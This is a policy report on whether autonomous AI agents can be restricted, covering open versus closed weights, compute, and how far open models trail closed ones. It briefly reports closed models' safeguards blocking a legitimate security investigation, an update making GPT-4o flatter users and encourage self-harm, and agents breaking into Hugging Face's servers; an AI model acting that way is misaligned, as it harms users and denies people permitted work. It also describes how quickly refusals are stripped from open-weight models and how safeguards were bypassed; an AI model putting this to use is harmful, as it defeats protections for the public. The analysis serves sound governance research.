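# How far autonomous AI agents can be restricted: open weights, commercial incentives and the concentration of computing power

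## What an autonomous agent is and what it means to restrict one

An autonomous AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a person approving each step. For example, a user might ask an agent to find and fix a fault in a program, or to compare suppliers and place an order. Companies began building many agents in late 2023, using large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent products, 24 of which were released or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025.

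An AI agent can take actions itself, such as breaking into a website, whereas a chatbot can only write the harmful code for a person to run. An agent's errors and misuse therefore take effect directly, which is why people want to restrict agents, though they disagree about whether anyone can. Some people think restriction is hopeless because anyone can download a capable model and because firms and states gain by using agents. Others reply that the strongest agents depend on scarce computing power and a handful of developers, which leaves a few control points, or places in the chain from chips to actions where someone can refuse, inspect or stop. Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides don't always mean the same thing by "agent" or "restrict".

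### The parts of an agent

The word "agent" has no standard definition. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the confusion back to the 1970s and shows that it persists among the leading developers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Its competitor Anthropic requires that the model "dynamically direct" its own process and use of tools. A fixed script that calls a model at set points could therefore count as an agent under OpenAI's definition but not under Anthropic's.

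*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) adopts the stricter reading, in which the language model determines the actions, their order and their number while the agent is running. Two runs of the same agent on the same task may therefore take different paths, and something the agent reads early can change what it does later. This matters for restriction because there is no list of steps for an inspector to check beforehand.

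To see who could control an agent, it helps to take it apart into the things a person would need in order to run one:

- A model, which is a large file of numbers called weights or parameters. It turns an input, such as a goal and a record of the work so far, into an output, such as the next action to try.
- Agent software (also called a scaffold or harness), an ordinary program around the model. It passes the goal to the model, carries out the action that comes back, adds the result to the record and goes round again. It also gives the model a memory.
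- Tools and permissions: the browser, files, email account or payment card that the software can reach, with the passwords and access rights that go with them.
- Hardware. The model needs chips to run on and the agent needs a computer to act on, and these are often different machines in different hands.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that some 30 governments and international bodies support by nominating experts, counts the tools as part of the scaffolding. For questions of control, it is better to treat the two separately, because programmers anywhere can write agent software, while some tools, such as a bank account, are available only through a particular institution.

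The parts of a commercial agent usually come from several companies. Customers of the business-software company HubSpot, for example, configure their own agents on its platform, which uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI, by contrast, supplies both the model and the agent software for its ChatGPT Agent and hosts the virtual computer on which it runs. At the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 products in their index relied on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Seven of the 30 had published their agent software. These figures suggest strong dependence on a few suppliers, but the selection favours that result. The index admits only finished products that need no software engineering and that come from large companies or have a large following, so it misses agents that people assemble themselves from a downloaded model.

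### Levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers intended it to operate without its user's involvement. They divide it into five levels, each named after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request |
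| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only to clear an obstacle or sign off a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs; has an emergency off-switch and no other control |

In Feng and colleagues' running example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. At level 4, the agent makes its own plan, chooses the datasets and stops only when it needs something like a password. At level 5, it delivers a finished report with its own analysis and figures. The model, tools, computer and request are the same at every level, so they conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from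 capability.

An ordinary chatbot conversation is at level 1, and Staufer and colleagues place turn-based assistants as a group at levels 1 to 3. Coding agents are harder to classify. Some that work in a terminal ask the user before they edit files or run commands. These fit level 4 if the user otherwise leaves them alone, and level 2 or 3 if the user keeps reworking the plan. An unattended agent, such as a business agent that starts work whenever a certain kind of email arrives, is at level 5. An agent that works without approval of each step is therefore at level 3 or above, with level 2 a borderline case.

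The scale describes how an agent is designed, which can differ from how it is used. A user who clicks "approve" on everything has turned a level 4 agent into something close to level 5, a problem that Feng and colleagues leave open. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) still uses the scale to decide how strictly an organisation should govern the agents it builds.

Autonomy also differs from what Feng and colleagues call agency, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator has high autonomy but low agency. One with a browser, a terminal and a company's files has much more agency, even if it constantly stops for advice. Someone who wants to restrict an agent can therefore take away tools or require more approvals. Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body issue certificates, which would state the highest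 level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. A change in any of these could invalidate the certificate. The scheme depends on developers submitting their agents for testing, and a person who has built an agent at home can raise its level by editing its software.

### Open, closed and distilled models

Whoever holds a model's weights can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or has approved, and outsiders use it by sending requests over the internet.

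People often call open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that in science and software, open source means publishing the code, data and methods so that others can check the work and build on it. Many developers of "open" models publish the weights but not the training data. Many open models also have licence terms too restrictive to meet the accepted definition of open-source software, according to *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by experts from AI companies, universities and civil society groups. The statement adds that published weights do not yet allow a full analysis of what a model does, the way published source code does for a program.

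The weights are the part of a model that matters for restriction, because running or fine-tuning a model doesn't require its original training data. Fine-tuning means training a model a little further on new examples to change its behaviour.

Capabilities can also spread when the weights stay secret. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It requires only the teacher's outputs, so a closed model can serve as the teacher. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. They also cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which used outputs of its reasoning model R1 to fine-tune another model, V3, reportedly for about $10,000. That sum excludes V3's original training, which was by far the larger job. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it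 helps followers catch up but gives them no direct way to overtake the leader.

### Training compute and inference compute

In AI, "compute" means both calculation and the hardware that does it. Calculation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers with a decimal part. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Training compute is the total used to make a model, and the developer pays for it once. Inference compute is the amount used each time the finished model runs.

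According to Bengio and colleagues, the first and largest stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model to produce a single answer, which is called inference, takes a tiny fraction of that computing power. Agents use a lot of inference because every step requires at least one more run of the model, but whoever uses the agent pays for it in small amounts.

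Regulation has so far focused on training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares this rule with an American order, since revoked, and with emerging British practice, and finds that none of the three imposes any duty on inference. The paper calls this a serious gap because developers can substitute inference compute for training compute. A capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model reasons at length or tries many times. Those figures are illustrative, but it is well established that longer reasoning during inference has brought large gains on hard problems. A limit on training compute therefore restricts which models exist more than it restricts what an agent built on one of them can do.

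### What "restrict" can mean

At least five different things go under the name of restricting an agent, and each needs someone different to act.

1. Nobody builds it. Someone prevents the training run, for instance by withholding the chips.
2. The developer builds it and doesn't release it. The agent may still be at work inside the company.
3. Someone withdraws it after release.
4. Only certain users can have it. A developer may vet its customers, or a licence may forbid certain uses.
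5. People can use it, but only for certain things. The limit may lie in the model's training, in the agent software, or in the outside systems that the agent tries to act on.

Real policies combine these. Bateman and colleagues recommend "precautionary friction" for the riskiest models. One form is staged release, in which a developer first limits access to a model and then gradually widens it. Another is structured access, which gives outsiders limited access for a particular purpose. Limits on action can work without any decision about the model. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes checks at the point where an agent is about to do something irreversible. The checks don't examine the agent's reasoning, but they require it to present evidence that an independent authority has vouched for, much as institutions have long required of people. The proposal comes with a working demonstration,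 but this doesn't show that banks or registries would adopt it.

Restrictions also differ in strength. A restriction may stop everyone, stop most people, or only delay them, and whether the weaker kinds are worth having depends on the harm. If a single group with a capable agent could cause a catastrophe, stopping most people isn't enough. But it could prevent most of the damage from fraud, which grows with the number of fraudsters.

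The available evidence mainly suggests that restrictions can stop most people. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or enforcing limits on models in use, and finds that fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology. They work against users of low or medium skill when the company running the model cooperates. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. These ratings are one author's judgments; a second rater checked seven of the twenty and agreed exactly on five. The ratings also concern large commercial providers, so they are probably too favourable for open-weight models, where many of the mechanisms lose their effectiveness.

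Any restriction that works through training cost will delay AI capabilities rather than prevent them, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability keeps falling. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge master's thesis, cites a projection from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that on current trends this cost drops about a thousandfold in five years. If that is even roughly right, a ban that relies on cost alone will eventually stop working. The delay can still help if people use it to build defences.

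### The two arguments

Kembery compares two pictures of AI, each of which supports an argument about agents. In "Big Compute", powerful models are expensive and few, and run in large data centres that authorities can track. In "Proliferation", models become smaller, easier to hide and easier to extend with tools; people can train them on scattered machines and download many of them for free.

Restriction fails because:

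- A1. Nobody can recall published weights or keep the safeguards in them intact.
- A2. Published models are close behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models existing at a given date. (The lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open-weight one; an estimate from 2024 that Özcan and colleagues cite put it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.)
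- A3. The rest of an agent is within reach: free agent software such as OpenClaw, ordinary tools, and hardware to buy or rent.
- A4. Those who could hold back gain by not doing so.

Restriction can work because:

- B1. The strongest models need training compute that few can gather.
- B2. Authorities can see that compute and withhold it. In the words of Sastry and colleagues, whom Kembery quotes, compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable".
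- B3. The few developers who hold the strongest models can control them.
- B4. Governments can govern release.

A1 proves little by itself. If published models trailed the best by ten years, nobody would worry much that they couldn't be recalled. If A2 and A3 also hold, anyone with some skill can have an agent nearly as good as the best. But this applies only to models that are already published. Developers and governments could still stop publishing, and the free models would then fall further behind the closed ones. Only A4 rules this out. The argument that restriction fails therefore rests on incentives at least as much as on the technical facts about weights, which tend to get most of the attention.

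B1 and B2 depend on each other, since scarce compute doesn't help a regulator who can't find it or cut it off. Together they would allow someone to prevent a model from being built. B3 and B4 concern who gets to use models that already exist, and on what terms.

Many of these claims are compatible. A1 to A3 could hold for every agent a year behind the frontier while B1 to B3 hold for the agents at it. Kembery takes a similar view, calling Big Compute empirically well founded and offering Proliferation as a supplement to it. The direct conflict is between A4 and the pair B3 and B4, over whether companies that profit from stronger agents will limit them, and whether governments that also profit will make them do so. A2 and B1 conflict less directly, since both can be true, in which case control over training compute gains about as much time as the lag lasts. Distillation adds to the tension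 between them, because it gives a follower part of the result without the full cost of training.

### One model, used in two ways

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights and also sells access to the model on its own servers, as DeepSeek did with R1 in 2025. Two small firms each want an agent that reads invoices from an inbox and pays them. One firm sends its requests to the developer's service. The other downloads the weights and runs them on a computer in its office. This is self-hosting, which means running a model on hardware that the user owns or rents, where the developer can't monitor its use. Both firms use identical weights, write their own agent software, and let the agent run unattended at level 5.

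It is too late in either case to stop anyone from building or releasing this model, but the developer can still withdraw the first firm's access. An agent needs its model at every step, so if the developer closes the account, the first firm's agent stops at its next step. The self-hosting firm's agent would keep running. Hugging Face, the main host from which people download open models, could delete its copy, which would deter newcomers who don't look elsewhere but wouldn't stop existing copies from running.

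The developer can also ask its customers who they are and turn some away. It can restrict who uses the downloaded copy only through the licence, and Özcan and colleagues describe the enforcement of such licences as often limited. If the second firm rents its hardware, the cloud company becomes a possible control point. Researchers have proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who train advanced models. Ansari thinks the idea also applies to inference in principle, but checking many small automated requests differs from checking a few large customers on long contracts.

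The developer's control over its own service is also limited. Bateman and colleagues warn that a closed model loses the safety advantage of being closed without proper monitoring of its use or enforcement of its terms, and the same applies to a hosted service like this one. The developer sees the requests that reach its model and can filter them, but it didn't write the firm's agent software, so it cannot make sure that a person approves each payment.

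An agent can be limited by its model's training or by the outside systems it uses, and a firm that downloads the model can remove only the first kind of limit. Training may have taught the model to refuse certain requests. The self-hosting firm can fine-tune those refusals away, while the firm that uses the service gets the model as the developer chooses to run it. But if the bank requires a second signature on any payment above a certain sum, neither firm's agent can complete such a payment without it. The bank can enforce this without knowing which model either agent uses.

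## Whether a published model can be recalled or kept safe

Premise A1 is that nobody can recall published weights or keep the safeguards in them intact. The claim about recall is easier to settle.

### What a developer gives up

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can still control it in several ways after release. Toh and Jain (2026) list these controls in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* and argue that the developer loses all of them over any downloaded copy.

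| Lever | Closed model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer sees requests and can look for abuse | The developer sees nothing |
| Rate limits | The developer caps each customer's use | Only the owner's hardware sets a cap |
| Account bans | The developer can shut a customer out | There is no account to close |
| Updates | The developer can change the model for everyone at once | The developer can publish a new version, which the owner may ignore |
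| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | The developer can delete its own files, but other copies still work |

In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people were downloading over 3 million times a month. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it couldn't have made anyone switch.

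Anthropic has also banned accounts after finding that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* reports that the company disabled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers after an order from the US government.

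The controls developers keep over closed models don't make those models safe. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) says that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts get past a model's safeguards about half the time. Customers can also train the refusals out of some closed models through the developer's fine-tuning service, but Toh and Jain point out that the provider can detect this attack and cut the customer off.

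Casper and colleagues know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies of open weights they already have. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agrees that nobody can withdraw released weights, although he opposes a ban on open-weight models.

### How easily refusals come off

Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out any separate filters that screen requests and answers. Removing the model's trained refusals takes more work because it requires changing the weights.

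In May 2026, the Financial Times worked with Alice, an AI safety company, to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3. This took less than ten minutes and no specialist hardware, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, and an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details. The demonstration covered only a few models and didn't measure how often such alterations succeed. Google didn't dispute the result, and called the problem a known technical challenge for all open models.

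The developer of one free program for removing safeguards told the newspaper that, by his own count, people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. He also said he had altered Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

Hugging Face's listings show the same growth. The site listed about 600 models altered by one common method in 2024 and over 6,000 in May 2026, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. By October 2026, CBS News found more than 8,000 under the corresponding search term. These counts are rough. They may include many versions of the same original, but they leave out models altered by other methods or shared elsewhere. They also don't measure how many people use the models.

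Most people who want an altered model can download one that someone else has made. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on being expensive to remove. If one skilled person spends $100 removing it and uploads the result, everyone else can get the altered model for free.

There is less evidence about what people do with these models, since they run on private machines. WXXI News gives a few anecdotes, including one from a cybercrime forum where a user recommended a removal program to another who wanted help with scam calls. People can also have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead.

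### Removing knowledge after training

If refusals can be removed this easily, a developer might do better to make sure the model lacks the dangerous knowledge in the first place. A model that contains no information about making pathogens can't explain how to make them, even after its refusals are removed.

Developers can apply some safeguards to a finished model. In "unlearning", the developer trains the model to do badly on a dangerous subject while trying to preserve its other abilities. In tamper-resistant training, the developer also tries to make later fine-tuning ineffective, for instance by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning and training the model to withstand it.

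These methods have done poorly in independent tests. Researchers measure resistance partly in fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Developers often report that their defended models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but Casper and colleagues find that the best defences last only several hundred when other people test them. More resistant defences tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Bengio and colleagues reported in their 2025 update that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. *TamperBench* (2026) describes nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and concludes that current defences largely fail.

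### Filtering the training data

Developers can also filter out documents about a dangerous subject before training, so the model never learns from them. This has held up much better. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, and an attacker then needed up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning to teach it the missing knowledge. The fine-tuning used 305 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

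Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that this would now cost less than $100 in computing time. They call safeguarding open-weight models an unsolved problem.

Their own experiment used models that learn patterns in protein sequences and that biologists use to predict the effects of mutations. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the data. The filter was fairly selective. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much in viral proteins.

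Leaving proteins out of the training data wasn't a durable safeguard, because fine-tuning on them restored the lost performance. Even for the largest model, the computing time cost only $47 to $79. The cost rose with the size of the model, which is some encouragement for developers of much larger ones. The estimate leaves out the attacker's skill and the work of finding the missing data, and good training material on weapons may not be as easy to get as protein sequences. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether a shortage of data would hold attackers back much.

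Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can remove a whole field of science fairly durably but does little against narrow topics or simple tendencies such as offensive language. Results also depend on how the filtering is done, and one test found OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss ineffective. Filtering out hacking knowledge is especially awkward because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers.

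Agents with web browsers raise a further difficulty, because they can search for information that was left out of their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model trained without material on biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a text that contained the answer. The gap in training might still slow an agent's search, since human experts search better than novices do, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

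In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering by keeping some of the removed documents and, at regular intervals during training, adjusting the model to make it worse at predicting them. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. After training, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data.

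With about 1 billion parameters, the filtered model needed 0.1 million tokens of medical text and the suppressed model needed 2.1 million, about 20 times as many. In the smallest model, the ratio was only 3. (These numbers are far below O'Brien's 305 million because the models, subjects and tests of recovery all differ.) The increase in the ratio with model size is promising, but 2.1 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model.

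### Modular training

Filtering also has a commercial drawback, because a developer that filters out virology must pay to train a second model if it wants to sell one with that knowledge to a vaccine laboratory. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between the technology company AE Studio and Anthropic, describes an attempt to avoid this by giving the model removable compartments.

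Each compartment is a small group of extra parameters reserved for one sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology compartment always learns from it, while the rest of the model learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main language experiment). Knowledge of virology therefore collects mostly in that compartment, which the developer can later delete while keeping the others.

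Roland and colleagues tested this with four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. One training run produced a model that could be used with any of the 16 combinations of these subjects. Deleting a compartment removed its subject about as well as filtering did, in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and was about as hard to reverse by fine-tuning. But their attacker had only about half a million tokens, and they expect that anyone with substantially more data or computing power could recover some of the deleted knowledge.

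The modular method worked better than filtering when half of the training text had no label to show its subject. On the subjects the models were not supposed to know, the filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while the modular model did only as well as one 60% of the way through. This could matter in practice, because no developer can perfectly label an internet-sized collection of text.

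For an open release, a developer could delete the sensitive compartments, publish what remains and keep the full model on its own servers for vetted customers. The published model would be about as hard to tamper with as a filtered one. The developer wouldn't have to give up the capability or pay for another training run, which might make it more willing to protect the published version. The research is still at an early stage, and Anthropic hasn't used the method in any Claude model or tested it at frontier scale, according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. Some dangerous knowledge may also be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

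Few developers report using even the existing methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what happens when someone fine-tunes the model to do harm. The other developers may have done more than they documented.

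### Watching and stopping an agent

All of these methods affect what a model knows or what it will agree to do, but none lets the developer see what a downloaded copy is doing, or stop it. For agents, losing this oversight may matter more than losing refusals. An agent can do a great deal of damage with ordinary skills such as writing emails and running code, which no developer would filter out because customers want them. The self-hosted agent that pays a firm's invoices could send money to the wrong people for weeks without any dangerous knowledge and without receiving any request it ought to refuse.

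According to CBS News, researchers at Mindgard, a company that sells protection for AI systems, spent a week getting past the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The model then created an assistant with fewer restrictions than its own. Mindgard also warns that such an agent could start a swarm of others, but this is speculation. If someone got past the safeguards on a private machine, Moonshot would have no way of noticing.

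Some techniques would help investigators identify a model after its release. A developer can hide an identifying mark in the weights, and researchers can compare two models to see whether one descends from the other. But common modifications can make current marks undetectable, and identifying a model doesn't stop it from running.

To keep the power to stop an agent, a developer has to hold something back. Casper and colleagues discuss three ways to do this:

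- The developer keeps some of the model's layers on its own server, so that every run needs its cooperation. Attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part, and can do so easily if it is small.
- The developer ties the model to particular secure chips, which many users wouldn't have.
- The developer publishes the model in encrypted form and keeps the exclusive ability to prepare inputs for it. Existing tools can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

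None of these is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because the user can't run the whole model independently. Casper and colleagues treat them as possible steps before full publication. A developer that then publishes the full model gives up the control these steps preserved.

### Hosts and their filters

Many people use open-weight models through a company that runs the models for them. This host can control a model in nearly all the ways that the developer of a closed model can, and it can add its own filters. For these customers, publication has mostly moved control from the developer to the host.

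However, a host can choose not to filter. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) describes a Palo Alto startup that advertises AI that "doesn't say no". Its latest model is a version of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, without many of the usual safeguards. It appeared within weeks of the original. If a careful host turns a customer away, the customer can go to a permissive one or download the weights. Filtering by hosts will therefore stop casual misuse better than determined misuse, unless the law places duties on all hosts.

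Sites that host models for download, such as Hugging Face, can also limit access to models trained for harmful purposes, but Casper and colleagues note that such sites struggle to find them among so many. The developer of the removal program mentioned above is already working to keep it available in case platforms take down altered models. He argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently.

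### Whether altered models are more capable

Removing a model's refusals adds no capability, which is another objection to worrying about altered models, though a limited one. The altered Llama 3.3 had no knowledge that the original lacked, so the harm it can do depends on how capable Meta's model already was.

OpenAI reasoned in a similar way before it released gpt-oss. It fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and judged that the result wasn't "substantially" more dangerous than existing models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that this standard shifts with each release, because the new model becomes one of the existing models against which a developer can compare the next. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

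The objection fails for alterations that go beyond removing refusals. Maiwald and colleagues' filtered models gained an ability that they lacked in their original form. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that a little fine-tuning, combined with longer reasoning, can raise a model's performance well above what was advertised. Toh and Jain conclude that a safety test of the original model is weak evidence about the safety of its altered versions. A developer can reduce this problem by attacking its own model before release, as OpenAI did, but it can use only the techniques that exist at the time, and people will still have the weights when better techniques appear.

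## How far open-weight models trail the strongest closed ones

Premise A2 is that open-weight models are close behind the strongest closed ones. Researchers measure the lag by picking a score on a test and counting the time between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight model to do so. For example, OpenAI released the closed model o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's open-weight R1 reached several of the same scores when it came out on 20 January 2025. On those tests the lag was about 4.3 months, according to *how far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong.

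*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how many days major open-weight releases since 2024 trailed the strongest closed models. It uses an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on a common scale. When their weights came out, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, R1 was 130 days behind and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model at the start of December 2026, was 64 days behind on its release in November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind.

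The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model is released. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, even though neither K3.1 Pro nor the closed model it had matched had changed. Estimates of the lag are therefore smallest just after a big open release.

All such figures measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's best open ones. Someone considering a restriction would rather know how long open models will take to match today's best closed ones, which nobody can measure until it happens.

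### Estimates and methods

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, compares models on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. For each day from January to late May 2026, Edwards and Emberson took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, up from three in Epoch's earlier estimate for January 2023 to October 2025.

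This rule is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up when its score is within the margin of error. If the model must score higher, the lag becomes six months. The average difference in scores was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, trailed the strongest closed models by about eight months. CAISI assumes that each AI model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and that the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate every model's ability on one scale. V4 Pro scored close to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. GPT-5.5, released the day before V4 Pro, had more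 than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has so far compared open and closed models only on hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model in that test was Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* later reached a similar figure for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, using a hacking-only version of Epoch's index.

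Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the result and notes that Mozilla advocates for open models.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Many benchmarks combined | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
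| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 on hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
| *how far behind are open models* | Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *how far behind are open models* | Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
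| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on one index | About 3 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference between estimates comes from the choice of tests. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included some that developers can't see. On a published set of mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97%, Opus 4.6 92% and GPT-5.5 100%. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 60% and GPT-5.5 78%.

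The LessWrong analysis found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with the lag on private ones almost twice as long. The likely reason is that developers train models on tasks that resemble the published tests, or fail to filter the tests out of the training data, which raises scores faster than general ability. The analysis suggests that the lag on real work is probably longer still, though it calls this speculation.

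Some of the gap on private benchmarks may not reflect a real difference in ability. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosts to keep the questions secret, and a host's faulty set-up can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark, which may have raised its closed models' scores.

The lag also tends to be longer on agents' work, which requires many actions in a row. On AISI's 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular hacking skill, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a whole network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks.

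CAISI had found a sharper contrast in late 2025, when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model almost matched GPT-5 on a test of general knowledge, with 89.3% against 89.8%, but scored 40% on one set of hacking tasks, against 73.5% for GPT-5.

One reason is that small differences in reliability compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step task about 61% of the time, but at 97% per step it will finish only about 22% of the time. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the agent can't recover from them. Real agents often can, which reduces the effect. Clark suggests another explanation in *Import AI 465*, that open-weight models can look strong on tests but generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with these models.

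Testers must also limit how many tokens a model may use per attempt, and a low limit hurts models that need a lot of text to reach an answer. When AISI raised the limit on its narrow tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, each open-weight model still matched the same closed model as before, so the limit doesn't explain the lag on those tasks.

Comparing models at equal token limits leaves out differences in price. AISI estimates that a full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so about 70 runs of V4 Pro cost the same as one run of Opus. The extra attempts make up for some of the lag on tasks where a single success is enough, but they don't help with a step that V4 Pro can never do.

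### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested its hacking ability and published their results within a week in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They compared it with GLM-5.2 and the most capable American closed models.

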